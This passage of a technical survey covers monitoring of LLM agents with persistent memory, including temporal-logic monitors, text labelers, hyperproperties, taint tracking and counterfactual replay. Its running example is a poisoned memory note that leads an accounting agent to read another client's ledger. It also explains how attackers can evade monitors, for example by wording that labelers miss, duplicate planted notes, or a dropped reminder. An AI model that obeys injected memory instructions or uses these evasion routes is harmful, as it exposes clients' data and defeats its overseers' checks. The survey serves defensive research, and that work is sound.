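The quickest way to build the missing benchmark is probably to add a second client to an existing one. MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues, is a good candidate once its code is public, because its sequences already carry memory between sessions. Each sequence would need records from another client that the agent's credential can access, some tasks that legitimately use both clients' records, and a log of every memory write and load.

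## What happens when the monitor must read events out of natural language?

R1 to R3 use facts that the harness can record, such as which session read which ledger. Other rules depend on what a text means, such as whether a note contains an instruction or whether a partner agreed to something in an email. Logs have no field for these facts, so a person or a program has to read the text and decide. Researchers call this step grounding. It lets a monitor check more, including the kind of harmful text that rules about tool calls mostly missed on R-Judge, but it introduces errors that the logic can't correct.

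### Recorded facts and judged statements

| Statement | Where the monitor gets it |
| --- | --- |
| Session s2 read Birch's ledger | fields of the tool call |
| Session s2 loaded m17 | fields of the load event |
| m17 comes from a session that handled outside email | label set by the harness |
| A partner approved the use of Birch's books in the firm's approval system | approve event |
| A partner agreed to it in an email | judgment about text |
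| m17 contains an instruction | judgment about text |
| m18 restates m17 | judgment about text |

The firm can sometimes turn a judged statement into a recorded one. If partners have to approve joint work by pressing a button, the monitor gets an approve event and nobody has to interpret "fine by me, go ahead". This is slightly less convenient for the partners, but it removes errors in interpreting their approvals.

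For other statements there is no button. R2 fires on a joint report even if the agent loaded m17 only for Acme's invoice format. To avoid that false alarm, the firm might narrow the rule to notes that tell the agent to do something:

> cross(s, d, t, t′) ∧ ∃m. ONCE (load(s, m) ∧ instruction(m))

The load and the read are still exact, but *instruction(m)* is now somebody's opinion of a text. (The narrower rule also misses poisoned notes that contain no command.)

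### Letting a language model label the events

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a *labeling function*, which takes the conversation so far and returns the set of basic statements that are true now. It often needs the whole conversation, because a reply such as "yes, go ahead" means nothing without the question before it. The function can be a keyword search, a trained classifier or a prompted language model.

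Their monitor, TRAC, checks these labels against a formula in ordinary temporal logic. After each step, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For example, if the rule is "the agent eventually fetches the invoice and later pays it", only EVENTUALLY pay remains once the agent has fetched the invoice. If the remaining formula becomes *false*, TRAC reports a violation. The researchers prove that TRAC's final verdicts are correct if the labeling function never makes a mistake.

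Instead of using temporal logic, a language model can judge the whole log. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and ran science experiments in text-based simulations, under rules such as "deliver package 1 before package 3". Small labeling models combined with TRAC found violations more accurately than the largest models did as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help, so their errors came from evaluating the temporal pattern as well as from identifying individual facts. The comparison favors TRAC somewhat, because the researchers used TRAC's own output on perfect labels as the correct answer.

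In a separate test on artificial logs, smaller models began to fail at recognizing "A, and later B" when about ten steps separated the two events. The strongest models could recognize this simple pattern across gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but became less accurate when the rule had many nested parts. Newer models may do better, but a monitor that evaluates the formula mechanically makes no mistakes of this kind and needs almost no compute.

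TemporalGuard applies the same division of labor to conversations. Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled presented it in July 2026 in *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations*. According to *SoK*, it treats a conversation as a trace, grounds each message into basic statements and checks rules about the past. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that TemporalGuard enforces these rules on the conversation up to the current point. An operator could use such a rule to stop an assistant from discussing an account before the customer has proved their identity. Like R2, this rule doesn't depend on future messages, so any wrong verdict must come from the labels or from how the rule is written.

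### SpecGuard's text matchers

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) maps text to basic statements without using a language model. It is designed to detect jailbreaks that a user spreads over several messages, and its 15 statements include "the user states a harmful objective", "the user asks to continue" and "the reply gives procedural detail". Hand-written text matchers search each message for evidence, and fixed conditions determine which statements that evidence supports.

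Ten temporal rules combine the statements. Four concern a single exchange and six concern two consecutive ones. One of the six is, in violation form,

> EVENTUALLY (harmful objective ∧ NEXT (continuation ∧ substantive help))

where *substantive help* is shorthand for a reply with concrete, usable content and no effective refusal. The researchers excluded statements such as "this reply is unsafe". With a label like that, the temporal rule would only repeat a classifier's verdict.

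They tested the system on 10,075 conversations and compared it with four guard models, which are language models trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The last column gives the highest detection rate among those four.

| Conversations | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | Harmful ones caught by the best guard model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% |
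| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |

Part of this gap comes from the systems' different thresholds. In English, the guard model that caught 48.8% of the harmful conversations flagged only 0.9% of the harmless ones. The guard models also judged each exchange on its own. A better test of the temporal rules is to compare results with and without the six rules that span two exchanges, keeping the labels fixed. With those six rules, the monitor caught another 172 harmful English conversations and flagged only 14 more harmless ones.

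Li and colleagues prove that their monitor evaluates the ten rules exactly, and they state that the proofs don't assume correct labels. The 10.7% therefore comes from wrong labels, or from rules that don't match the benchmark's definition of harm. The experiments used existing attacks, and nobody rewrote the messages to get past the matchers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers do so.

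### When the text no longer contains the answer

Some statements can't be grounded by any labeler because the text doesn't contain the necessary information. Ferrando's condition, which came up earlier with the missing client names, also applies here. Exact answers are possible if and only if histories that give the monitor the same input always have the same correct answer. To prove this, let $obs(\tau)$ be what the monitor receives of history $\tau$, and $b(\tau)$ the correct answer, as before. An exact monitor is a function $\hat b$ with $b(\tau) = \hat b(obs(\tau))$ for every history the system can produce.

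Suppose first that $\hat b$ exists and that two histories look the same to the monitor. Then

$$b(\tau) = \hat b(obs(\tau)) = \hat b(obs(\tau')) = b(\tau'),$$

so they have the same correct answer. Now suppose instead that the condition is true. For each possible view $w$, pick any history $\tau$ with $obs(\tau) = w$ and define $\hat b(w) = b(\tau)$. It doesn't matter which history we pick, because all histories with that view have the same answer. So $\hat b$ is an exact monitor, which completes the proof.

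Suppose m17 reads "An outside email says to check Acme's totals against Birch's ledger," and a memory manager shortens it to m18: "Check Acme's totals against Birch's ledger." In another possible history, a partner dictates those same words, and the agent stores them as m18. Suppose also that the log has no origin labels or derivation links, so the monitor has to infer m18's origin from its text. The text is the same in both histories, but the entry is untrusted in the first and trusted in the second. Ferrando's result therefore rules out an exact monitor on that view.

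A larger language model would not help. It might learn that 19 in 20 notes with this wording come from partners, but it would still have to either miss the one that doesn't or flag all 20. Flagging them all is the safe choice, but Ferrando notes that such caution may also reject safe requests and doesn't recover the lost distinction. The event derive(m17, m18) does recover it, as does an origin label that the harness copies when it rewrites the entry.

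Labels can discard information in the same way. If a partner writes "use Birch's March figures for Acme's report" and the labeler reduces this to *consent*, the monitor can't distinguish it from consent to something else. Even leaving out irrelevant messages can change a verdict. In Ferrando's example, a rule requires approval within the last six observations. If a filter removes routine diagnostic events before the monitor counts them, an old approval appears more recent than it is.

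### How labeling errors add up

Suppose the firm's rule is ALWAYS (no stored note contains an instruction), and the labeler wrongly reports an instruction in 0.1% of harmless notes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over $n$ harmless notes is $1-(1-0.001)^n$. For 10,000 notes it is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

The firm should expect about ten false alarms, which a reviewer could handle. But if a *false* verdict is final, the monitor's verdict will almost certainly be wrong by the end. To keep the chance of any false alarm under 1%, the labeler could make only about one such error per million notes.

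Measured error rates are much higher than that. Alamdari and colleagues tested six language models as labelers and found accuracy of 98% to 99% in the science environment and 87% to 99% in the cooking one, but only 77% to 79% in the truck environment. If a labeler wrongly reported a violation in 1% of harmless events, at least one false alarm within 69 events would be more likely than not.

The chance of missing a label also grows with the number of judged statements a rule needs. If a rule needs three and the labeler catches each 90% of the time, it catches all three with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%. With five statements, this falls to 59%. The narrowed version of R2 needs only one judged statement, so its detection rate stays at 90%, provided the log records the load and the read correctly.

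Recorded events also limit false alarms, because a wrong *instruction* label can cause one only when a session loads that note and reads another client's data. At the 0.1% error rate, a joint report that loads 50 harmless notes has a 4.9% chance of loading at least one with a wrong label. The chance rises to 86% in a system like HERMES, where a session would load all 2,000 notes in a store.

All these figures depend on errors being independent, but real errors tend to be correlated. In the truck environment, a 7-billion-parameter model and much larger ones had almost the same accuracy, which suggests that something about the environment caused errors in all of them. If so, a vote among the six would not have helped much. An attacker can also search for wording that the labeler misses, so a labeler that catches 90% of ordinary instructions may catch none of the attacker's.

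The attacker can address the labeler directly, since the labeler reads the attacker's text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the defense that Nikolaou and colleagues extend, gives untrusted text to a separate language model that has no tools. An injected instruction can't make that model act, but it can still change the value the model returns. CaMeLoT therefore gives such values the lowest of its four levels of trust. Likewise, if a language model finds "the partner agrees" in an outside email, the firm should not count that finding as an approve event.

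### One wrong label can last forever

ONCE p stays true after the first event at which p is true, so a single false label makes it permanently wrong. At the same 0.1% error rate, the chance of at least one false label is 9.5% after 100 events and 63% after 1,000.

The effect depends on where the ONCE is in the rule. If the labeler wrongly finds an instruction in Acme's invoice template, the narrowed R2 will fire on every joint report that loads the template. This is annoying, but somebody will notice. Now suppose the rule is

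> ALWAYS (cross-client read → ONCE consent)

and the labeler mistakes "thanks, looks good" for consent. From then on the rule permits every cross-client read and never raises an alarm. The keyword search that mistook Slack calls for approvals had the same effect.

SpecGuard is similarly designed so that later messages can't change an earlier label, and a conversation stays in violation once it has matched a forbidden pattern. This makes alarms reproducible, but a harmless conversation that is matched by mistake also stays in violation.

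A variant of TRAC restarts the formula after each final verdict, partly because labels may be wrong. This works when the rule doesn't depend on anything from before the restart. But Ferrando warns that resetting a monitor can delete approvals, revocations and other history that it still depends on. For R2, a reset would erase m17's untrusted label, just as a crash would. Correcting the wrong label and replaying the stored log is safer.

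### Working with uncertain labels

The labeler can answer "unknown" when a text is unclear, so the monitor needs three truth values. "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown. Under the narrowed R2, an unknown label on m17 therefore has no effect in sessions that never read another client's data. When the label does affect the result, the firm has to decide in advance whether to let the operation go ahead (*fail-open*, in Ferrando's terms) or block it (*fail-closed*). If the labeler answers "unknown" for 2% of notes, a joint report that loads 50 notes has a 64% chance of including at least one unknown, so a fail-closed policy would block most such reports.

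The firm also needs to keep "unknown" separate from "inconclusive". The verdict on R2 stays inconclusive until someone breaks the rule, so a gate that blocked on every inconclusive verdict would block everything.

Another option is to keep the labeler's probability. In *TL;QR* (2026), a language model judges statements about public speeches, and a symbolic engine handles ordering and counting. The paper uses yes-or-no labels and proposes calibrated confidence as an extension. Probabilities are calibrated if, among notes the labeler rates at 10%, about 10% contain an instruction. The monitor can combine calibrated probabilities, but small risks add up. If a session loads 50 notes, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an instruction, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

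A firm can also choose the alarm threshold using labeled examples. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes CRC Monitor, which is designed to catch as many unsafe outputs as possible while keeping false alarms below a limit set by the user. The reliability of that limit depends on the examples. In the mathematics tests, another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labeled which solutions were correct, so the limit is relative to those labels. The accounting firm would need its own labeled notes, and attackers who write in a new style could make the threshold useless.

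Expiry limits how long an error can last. If *consent* counts for only 100 events, the chance that a false consent is in force at any moment stays at 9.5%, whereas without expiry it would climb toward certainty. This works well for approvals, since the only drawback is that partners have to approve again. Expiry is a poor choice for *instruction* labels because an attacker can wait until the label expires, as with the 14-day limit on R2.

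Human reviewers can correct labels, but checking every flag takes time. At the 0.1% rate, a service that stores 100,000 notes a day would get about 100 false flags, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take one person more than eight hours. Reviewing only the notes behind an R2 alarm would take far less time. Neither approach finds instructions that the labeler missed, because reviewers see only flagged notes. If they also checked a random 1% of all notes, they would have a 1% chance of finding any given malicious note that the labeler missed.

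### Translating written policies into formulas

The results for TRAC and SpecGuard leave out another source of error, because researchers wrote the formulas by hand or compiled them from an existing formal language. A firm usually starts from a paragraph in a handbook. Take "no reading across clients until a partner approves", which has at least two plausible translations:

> ALWAYS (cross-client read → ONCE approve)

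> (no cross-client read) UNTIL approve

Both formulas forbid a read before the first approval. The UNTIL version also requires that an approval eventually happens, so a finished session with no read and no approval satisfies the first formula but violates the UNTIL version. The partners may have meant that each read needs a fresh approval, which neither formula requires.

A translated formula can be syntactically valid and still mean the wrong thing. *LTLGuard* (2026) measured validity and correctness for small language models, counting a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the expected one. With a plain prompt, Mistral-Nemo-12B wrote valid formulas 51.4% of the time and correct ones 31.4% of the time. Forcing the output to follow the grammar and supplying relevant examples raised these figures to 92.8% and 67.1%, so about a quarter of the model's answers were valid formulas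 for the wrong rule. The smaller Mistral-7B also reached 92.8% validity, but only 38.5% of its formulas were correct.

Larger models write cleaner formulas. Nikolaou and colleagues asked four models for formulas covering AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, and counted a task as clean if every formula was valid and used only names from a given list. GPT-4.1 nano produced 12 clean tasks, GPT-4.1 mini 79, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 and Claude Haiku 4.5 96. Most of GPT-4.1 nano's failures were invented names. In a monitor, an invented name can be worse than a syntax error. If a formula refers to *partner_ok* but the log contains only *approve*, the condition ONCE partner_ok is never true and the rule fires on every read. If the formula uses an invented name for the forbidden action, the rule never fires.

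In their own method, the model fills in one of ten templates, such as "b is allowed only after a", instead of writing the formula itself. Ordinary code then checks the names and produces the formula. With this method, all 97 tasks were clean. Clean formulas may still not match what users wanted, so the researchers also checked whether the formulas required the right state-changing actions. They did so exactly in 85 tasks, or 88 with credit for actions that the user wanted only under some condition. The banking tasks were the hardest, with 12 of 16 correct. This check doesn't test the order of the actions. Order mattered in some of a further 20 hand-picked cases, where the generated formulas were all equivalent to handwritten ones.

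An error in the formula affects every session, but the firm only has to get the formula right once and can test it before use. The partners can agree on the correct verdicts for a few short traces and check that the translated rule produces them. The traces should include awkward orderings, such as an untrusted overwrite of m17 after s2 has loaded it, because the faulty version of R2 with two separate ONCE conditions passes simpler tests.

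## Can a monitor establish that a memory caused a later action?

R4 forbids any cross-client read that would not have happened without some memory entry. The accounting trace shows that the agent read Birch's ledger after loading m17, but determining whether m17 caused the read would require a run without that entry, which nobody recorded. A better labeler wouldn't help, because it can only label events that happened.

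### Noninterference and hyperproperties

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a rule of this kind, called noninterference, in 1982 to protect secrets. It requires that users with a low security clearance observe no difference if every command given by users with a high clearance is removed. For the accounting agent, memory entries take the place of the high-clearance users' commands, and cross-client reads take the place of the low-clearance users' observations. Removing m17 must then leave the agent's cross-client reads unchanged.

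Noninterference is slightly stricter than R4, which only forbids reads that an entry causes. If a colleague's note tells the agent never to open Birch's books for Acme work, removing the note might add a read, which would violate noninterference but not R4.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why no single trace can settle such a rule. Suppose a partner asks the agent to prepare Acme's accounts and look into any odd totals. Here is what the agent does with m17 in memory, and what it might do without it:

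> with m17: request, load(m17), read(Birch ledger)

> without m17: request, read(Acme ledger)

Together, these traces show a violation of R4. The first trace isn't a violation on its own, because the agent might have opened Birch's ledger even without m17, to see how a similar business had recorded the same item. The second trace would then be *request, read(Birch ledger)*, and the agent would obey R4. The second trace isn't a violation on its own either, because an agent that obeys R4 by opening only Acme's ledger, with or without m17, also produces it.

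Clarkson and Schneider therefore state such rules about whole systems. They model a system as the set $T$ of all traces it can produce. An ordinary rule is a set of permitted traces, and a system obeys it if every trace in $T$ belongs to that set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted systems, so it is a set of sets of traces. For deterministic systems, noninterference is the hyperproperty

$$\forall t \in T\ \exists t' \in T:\ \text{high}(t') \text{ is empty and } \text{low}(t') = \text{low}(t),$$

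where high(*t*) lists the high users' inputs in *t*, and low(*t*) lists the events that low users can observe. Every run needs a partner run with no high inputs in which low users observe the same events.

By contrast, their example "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is an ordinary rule, because a single trace can violate it. R2 has the same form.

### What a HyperLTL monitor can decide

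HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, adds variables for traces to propositional temporal logic. A formula can then refer to several runs at once, with a subscript on each statement to show which run it is about. For the single entry m17, R4 becomes

$$\forall \pi\, \exists \pi':\ \text{same}(\pi,\pi') \wedge \neg\text{EVENTUALLY } load_{\pi'} \wedge (\text{EVENTUALLY } cross_{\pi} \to \text{EVENTUALLY } cross_{\pi'}).$$

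In words, for every run π there is a run π′ that starts from the same request and the same memories other than m17, never loads m17, and contains a cross-client read if π does.

A monitor can't determine from recorded sessions whether this formula holds. If the log contains no suitable partner for s2, a later session might still provide one, so the monitor can't report a violation. It can't report success either, because a later session might start from a request that nobody has made before. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that this problem affects a large class of "for every run there is another run" formulas. The exceptions are mostly uninteresting, such as formulas in which each run can serve as its own partner.

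The firm could instead require that any two runs that differ only in m17 agree on whether they contain a cross-client read. This rule has the form "for all π and all π′", so two finite traces are enough to show a violation, and no later session can undo it. A rule whose violations can always be shown with a fixed number *k* of finite traces is called a *k*-safety hyperproperty. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Safety Hyperproperties* (Agrawal, 2015) develops runtime monitors for some of these. According to *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), Agrawal and Bonakdarpour also showed how to recognize certain monitorable HyperLTL formulas from their syntax. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that a monitor can never confirm a "for all" formula of this kind unless it is trivially true, so, as with R1, the monitor can only report violations.

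Language models complicate both versions because they usually choose their words partly at random. Two runs with the same request and the same memory may differ by chance, so the "for all" version can attribute a difference to m17 that it didn't cause. The "there is" version can miss an effect that m17 does have. If the agent opens Birch's ledger in even one in a thousand runs without m17, that run can serve as the partner for every run with m17, and the formula is true even if m17 makes the read almost certain.

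Another example from Clarkson and Schneider suggests a better form for R4. They consider a rule that the mean response time *over all executions* must be under one second. A few slow executions don't break it, because it is a rule about the whole set. Similarly, R4 could limit how much an entry raises the probability of a cross-client read:

$$P(\text{read with m17 in memory}) - P(\text{read without m17}) \le \varepsilon.$$

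The firm has to choose ε, and it needs many runs to estimate the two probabilities.

### Storing sessions to compare them

Sessions reach the accounting firm's monitor one after another, with no limit on their number. Finkbeiner and colleagues call this the unbounded sequential model. The simplest monitor stores every trace and compares each new one with all the others. If a large service ran 10,000 sessions a day and each trace took 20 kB, the monitor would hold 73 GB after a year and compare the next session with 3.65 million earlier ones.

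For some rules, the monitor can store much less. If all runs must behave identically in some respect, it needs to store only the first run. But if runs must agree on *q* whenever they agree on *p*, it has to store the *q* for each *p* seen so far. The "for all" version of R4 is of this second type, with the request and memory as *p* and the presence of a cross-client read as *q*. The tool RVHyper deletes a stored trace when another trace imposes at least the same requirements on future ones. When traces begin the same way, it can also store the shared part only once.

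For R4, the monitor could reduce each session to a short code for its request and memory contents, plus one bit for the read. At 40 bytes per session, a year's sessions would take 146 MB. The more serious problem is that the monitor would have few pairs to compare, because two ordinary sessions will rarely have the same request, ledgers and memories apart from m17.

Stucki and colleagues propose *gray-box* monitoring, which gives the monitor some information about how the system works. Suppose the ledger tool opens Birch's books only for a caller who supplies a random job code, and m17 is the only place where the agent could have found that code. Analyzing the tool would then show that the agent had practically no chance of making the read without m17, so the monitor could report a violation from s2 alone. Stucki and colleagues tested their approach by analyzing ordinary program code to check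 whether a program collects more personal data than it uses. Their monitor may return "inconclusive" when the analysis isn't precise enough. For the accounting agent, the analysis could cover the harness and tools, but it would reveal little about which call the language model would make.

### Taint labels as a substitute

Taint tracking needs only one trace because it checks whether an action came after contact with a memory, rather than whether the memory caused the action. R2 checks this for entries that a session loads, and R3 also follows chains of derived entries. This test causes false alarms. For example, both rules flag a joint report when the agent loads m17 only for Acme's invoice format.

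The monitor can also miss a real cause. Suppose the agent keeps a trusted reminder, "Acme work uses Acme's ledger only", which expires unless the agent renews it at the end of each session. In one session, the agent loads m17, reads that the reminder is no longer necessary, and so doesn't renew it. In the next session, the agent loads only trusted notes, finds no reminder and opens Birch's ledger. Without m17, the agent would have renewed the reminder and not opened Birch's ledger, so this breaks R4. But R2 and R3 don't fire, because the missing renewal has no label and nothing that the agent loaded in the last session came from m17.

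### What FIDES guarantees

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. For example, if Acme and the firm may read Acme's ledger, and Birch and the firm may read Birch's, then only the firm may read a report based on both. FIDES would stop the agent from emailing that report to either client.

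FIDES can't detect which parts of the context a model used, so it gives the model's response the combined label of the whole context. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy, such as "a consequential call must be trusted". On its own, this check would raise the same false alarm on the joint report as R2 does.

To avoid that, FIDES hides untrusted data from the model that chooses the tool calls. If the agent loads m17, that model sees only the name of the variable holding the text. As in CaMeL, a second model without tools can read the note and answer a question about it. FIDES can restrict the answer to a short list, such as three invoice formats, so an attacker has almost no way to pass an instruction through it. The policy can then allow the agent to use the answer and read Birch's ledger for the joint report. Nobody has to work out afterward what m17 caused, because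 its text never reaches the model that chose the read. Hiding the text would also defeat the reminder trick, unless the agent opened the variable.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without using the restricted answers. In the attack tests, an ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 injected tasks. With the checks, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any, after the researchers corrected cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. They had labeled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, so a firm with less accurate labels should expect less protection. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

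| Tasks | No checks | Checks, nothing hidden | FIDES with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Checks alone made the agent much less useful everywhere except in travel, where the policy allowed many tools even after contact with untrusted data. Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss elsewhere but made travel tasks harder, because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

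FIDES's formal guarantee is *explicit secrecy*, which means that running any fixed sequence of tool calls on two databases that differ only in their secret data leaves the same public data in both. Because the sequence is fixed, the guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could infer from *which* sequence the agent chose. The reminder example has the same gap, with untrusted data in place of secrets, because m17 affects whether the agent makes a call. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic.

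Noninterference would cover the choice of sequence, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because enforcing it would essentially forbid any call that may change public data after any call that may read secret data. Similarly, a monitor that had to rule out every influence of m17 by observing a single run would have to treat every action after m17 as caused by it.

### Rerunning the session without the entry

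*Monitoring hyperproperties with circuits* (2022) notes that methods for monitoring hyperproperties often assume that the monitor can restart an execution. For an agent, restarting means *counterfactual replay*, in which the firm restores everything as it was before s2, removes m17 and runs the session again. *No Attacker Needed* used paired runs of this kind to measure how one user's explanation affected another user's task. Every read that breaks R4 also breaks R1, so the firm can limit replays to sessions in which R1 fired.

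One rerun isn't enough when the model's output is partly random. Suppose the firm runs s2 20 times with m17 and 20 times without it, and the agent reads Birch's ledger in 18 of the runs with m17 and 1 of the runs without it. If the true rates are 90% and 5%, a single pair of runs would show a read with m17 and none without it only 0.90 × 0.95 = 86% of the time. The 40 runs together are strong evidence, because if m17 made no difference, a split at least this lopsided toward reads with m17 would occur about 3 times in 100 million.

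That shows that m17 makes the read more likely, but R4 is about the particular read at event 7. Of 100 sessions with m17, about 90 would contain the read, and at most about 5 would have contained it without m17. So at least 85 of the 90 reads, or 94%, would not have happened without m17. If the two rates are right, the firm can therefore be at least 94% confident that m17 caused the read at event 7. Both rates are uncertain because each comes from only 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the rate without m17 extends to about 25%.

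The replay must also start from the same outside conditions. If the firm investigates in July, Birch's ledger may contain new entries, and the model's developer may have replaced the model. The firm can reuse the tool results in the original log, but if the agent makes a different call without m17, the log will have no result for it. The firm would therefore need copies of the ledgers, mailbox and memory store from before s2. The tools must act only on these copies, or 40 runs could send 40 real emails.

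The firm must also decide when to remove m17. Deleting it just before s2 tests only its direct effect on that session. But if 15 other sessions ran in the three weeks after s1, some of them may have loaded m17 and changed other notes because of it. To find out what would have happened if the agent had never stored m17, the firm would have to rerun all 15 sessions and then s2. Twenty repetitions would take 320 session runs instead of 20. Only the longer replay could detect the reminder trick, because m17 had its effect before the session that read the ledger.

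### Two entries that are each enough

Removing one entry at a time can fail even if the firm runs each test a thousand times. Suppose the attacker sent two emails, and the agent stored a second note, m21, with the same instruction as m17. The results might be:

| Entries in memory | Runs that read Birch's ledger |
| --- | --- |
| m17 and m21 | 18 of 20 |
| m21 only | 18 of 20 |
| m17 only | 18 of 20 |
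| neither | 1 of 20 |

Removing either note alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one at a time would find that neither caused the action. An attacker could plant duplicates to defeat the test, but they also arise on their own. In the MemoryDojo experiments, A-MEM often retrieved a poisoned entry's descendants along with it. Lineage records would let the firm remove m17 and all its descendants together, but they wouldn't connect notes from two separate emails.

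Testing every combination soon requires a lot of runs. Ten suspect entries have 1,024 combinations, which would take 20,480 runs at 20 runs each. Removing all the untrusted entries at once takes far fewer. If the reads stop, the firm has shown that untrusted memory caused them, and it can put entries back in groups to find out which ones are enough to cause the reads.

Formal work on causality deals with the same problem. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) points out that marking the responsible events on a trace doesn't show whether each was enough by itself or whether they mattered only together. In the theory of temporal causality, which Coenen and colleagues proposed, a cause is therefore a temporal property, not a set of events. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, compare its three conditions to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's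 well-known definition of actual causality. Roughly, the conditions are:

- The actual trace has both the cause and the effect.
- In the most similar traces without the cause, the effect is absent too.
- No narrower property meets the first two conditions.

When notes m17 and m21 are duplicates, "the agent loaded m17" isn't a cause of the read, because the most similar trace without it still contains m21 and the read. But "the agent loaded m17 or m21" is a cause, because the read doesn't happen in the most similar trace without either note. If the agent had needed both notes, perhaps because m17 gave the instruction and m21 gave the ledger's location, the cause would be "the agent loaded m17 and m21".

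The theory also defines "most similar" precisely. Under one definition, trace A is at least as close to the actual trace as trace B is if every change in A also appears in B. So the comparison shouldn't remove an unrelated note along with m17. But the theory is meant for systems whose possible traces are known, for example from a model checker. For a language model, the firm would have to estimate the missing traces by replay, and the definition would have to allow for chance.

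### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for causes in finished logs without rerunning the agent. It distinguishes three ways untrusted data can affect a sensitive tool call. In *explicit content propagation*, the untrusted text appears in the call's arguments, possibly reworded. In *implicit control influence*, the text influences which call the agent makes but does not appear in the call. In *asynchronous provenance reuse*, the influence passes through memory or between sessions.

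NeuroTaint's cross-session example uses Mem0, a memory system. On day 1, an agent stores a document as a note in memory. The document contains a confidential forecast that "Project Atlas" will bring in $84.6 million. On day 4, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and writes the figure into the report. NeuroTaint saves the document's label with the note and restores it when the agent retrieves the note. It then compares the report's text with the original document. The restored label alone doesn't trigger an alarm.

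The comparison looks for exact copies, partial copies and passages with similar meaning. If it finds none, NeuroTaint gives a language model the agent's history, with the untrusted text replaced by a neutral phrase such as "No relevant information found", and asks the model whether the agent would still make the same call. For the accounting agent, the question would be whether it would still read Birch's ledger without m17. This is the question in R4, but the answer is a model's prediction of what another model would do. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time, so in the duplicate-note example, correct predictions would rule out both m17 and m21 as causes.

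Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, half of them with untrusted influence. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES that raises an alarm when it finds a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool.

| Scenarios | Total | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All with untrusted influence | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
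| Implicit control influence | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| All without influence | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Similar topic but no influence | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint's F1 score was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. NeuroTaint found the smallest share of real cases on the Mem0 framework, where it found 7 of 10.

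The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because its developers designed it to block unsafe calls, not to explain finished ones. It raised alarms on harmless scenarios because its policy treats contact as influence, and the benchmark gives no credit for hiding data from the model. FIDES missed most cross-session cases because its labels disappeared when the session ended. But the formal model of Costa and colleagues also labels stored data, so a version that saved labels with each memory entry could carry m17's label into s2. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

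The last row of the table matters most for R4. In these 14 scenarios, the agent's output was on the same topic as the untrusted text but didn't come from it, and NeuroTaint flagged all of them. It could easily do the same with a joint report if the agent loads an irrelevant note about Acme's accounts. The researchers labeled each scenario by its design and didn't rerun the agent to check what caused each call. When they switched the agent from GPT-4.1 mini to Claude Opus 4.6, the share of influence scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Part of the drop probably occurred because the stronger model ignored the planted text in some scenarios, so there was no influence to detect.

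NeuroTaint's findings could still help the firm decide which entries to remove first in a replay. The audit averages 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. It runs only after the agent has finished, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but by the time it connects m17 to event 7, the agent has already read Birch's ledger.

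## Should the forbidden read be detected, blocked or made impossible?

To prevent event 7 instead of auditing it afterward, the firm can hold the read until a monitor has checked it. Or it can set up the agent's tools so that the agent cannot request Birch's ledger during an Acme session, in which case m17's origin may not matter.

### Which rules can be enforced

In 2000, Fred Schneider studied monitors that can only halt a program. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has to stop the program just before a bad prefix is complete, and a program can break other rules without producing a bad prefix. The monitor could enforce R2 by ending session s2 before event 7. But this would also end any legitimate work in the session, and halting an agent never makes anyone erase m17.

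A later kind of monitor, the edit automaton, can also suppress an event or insert one of its own, so it could refuse the ledger read and let the agent finish Acme's accounts. It can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties by holding events back until they turn out to be harmless. Holding events back helps little with an agent, which usually needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next.

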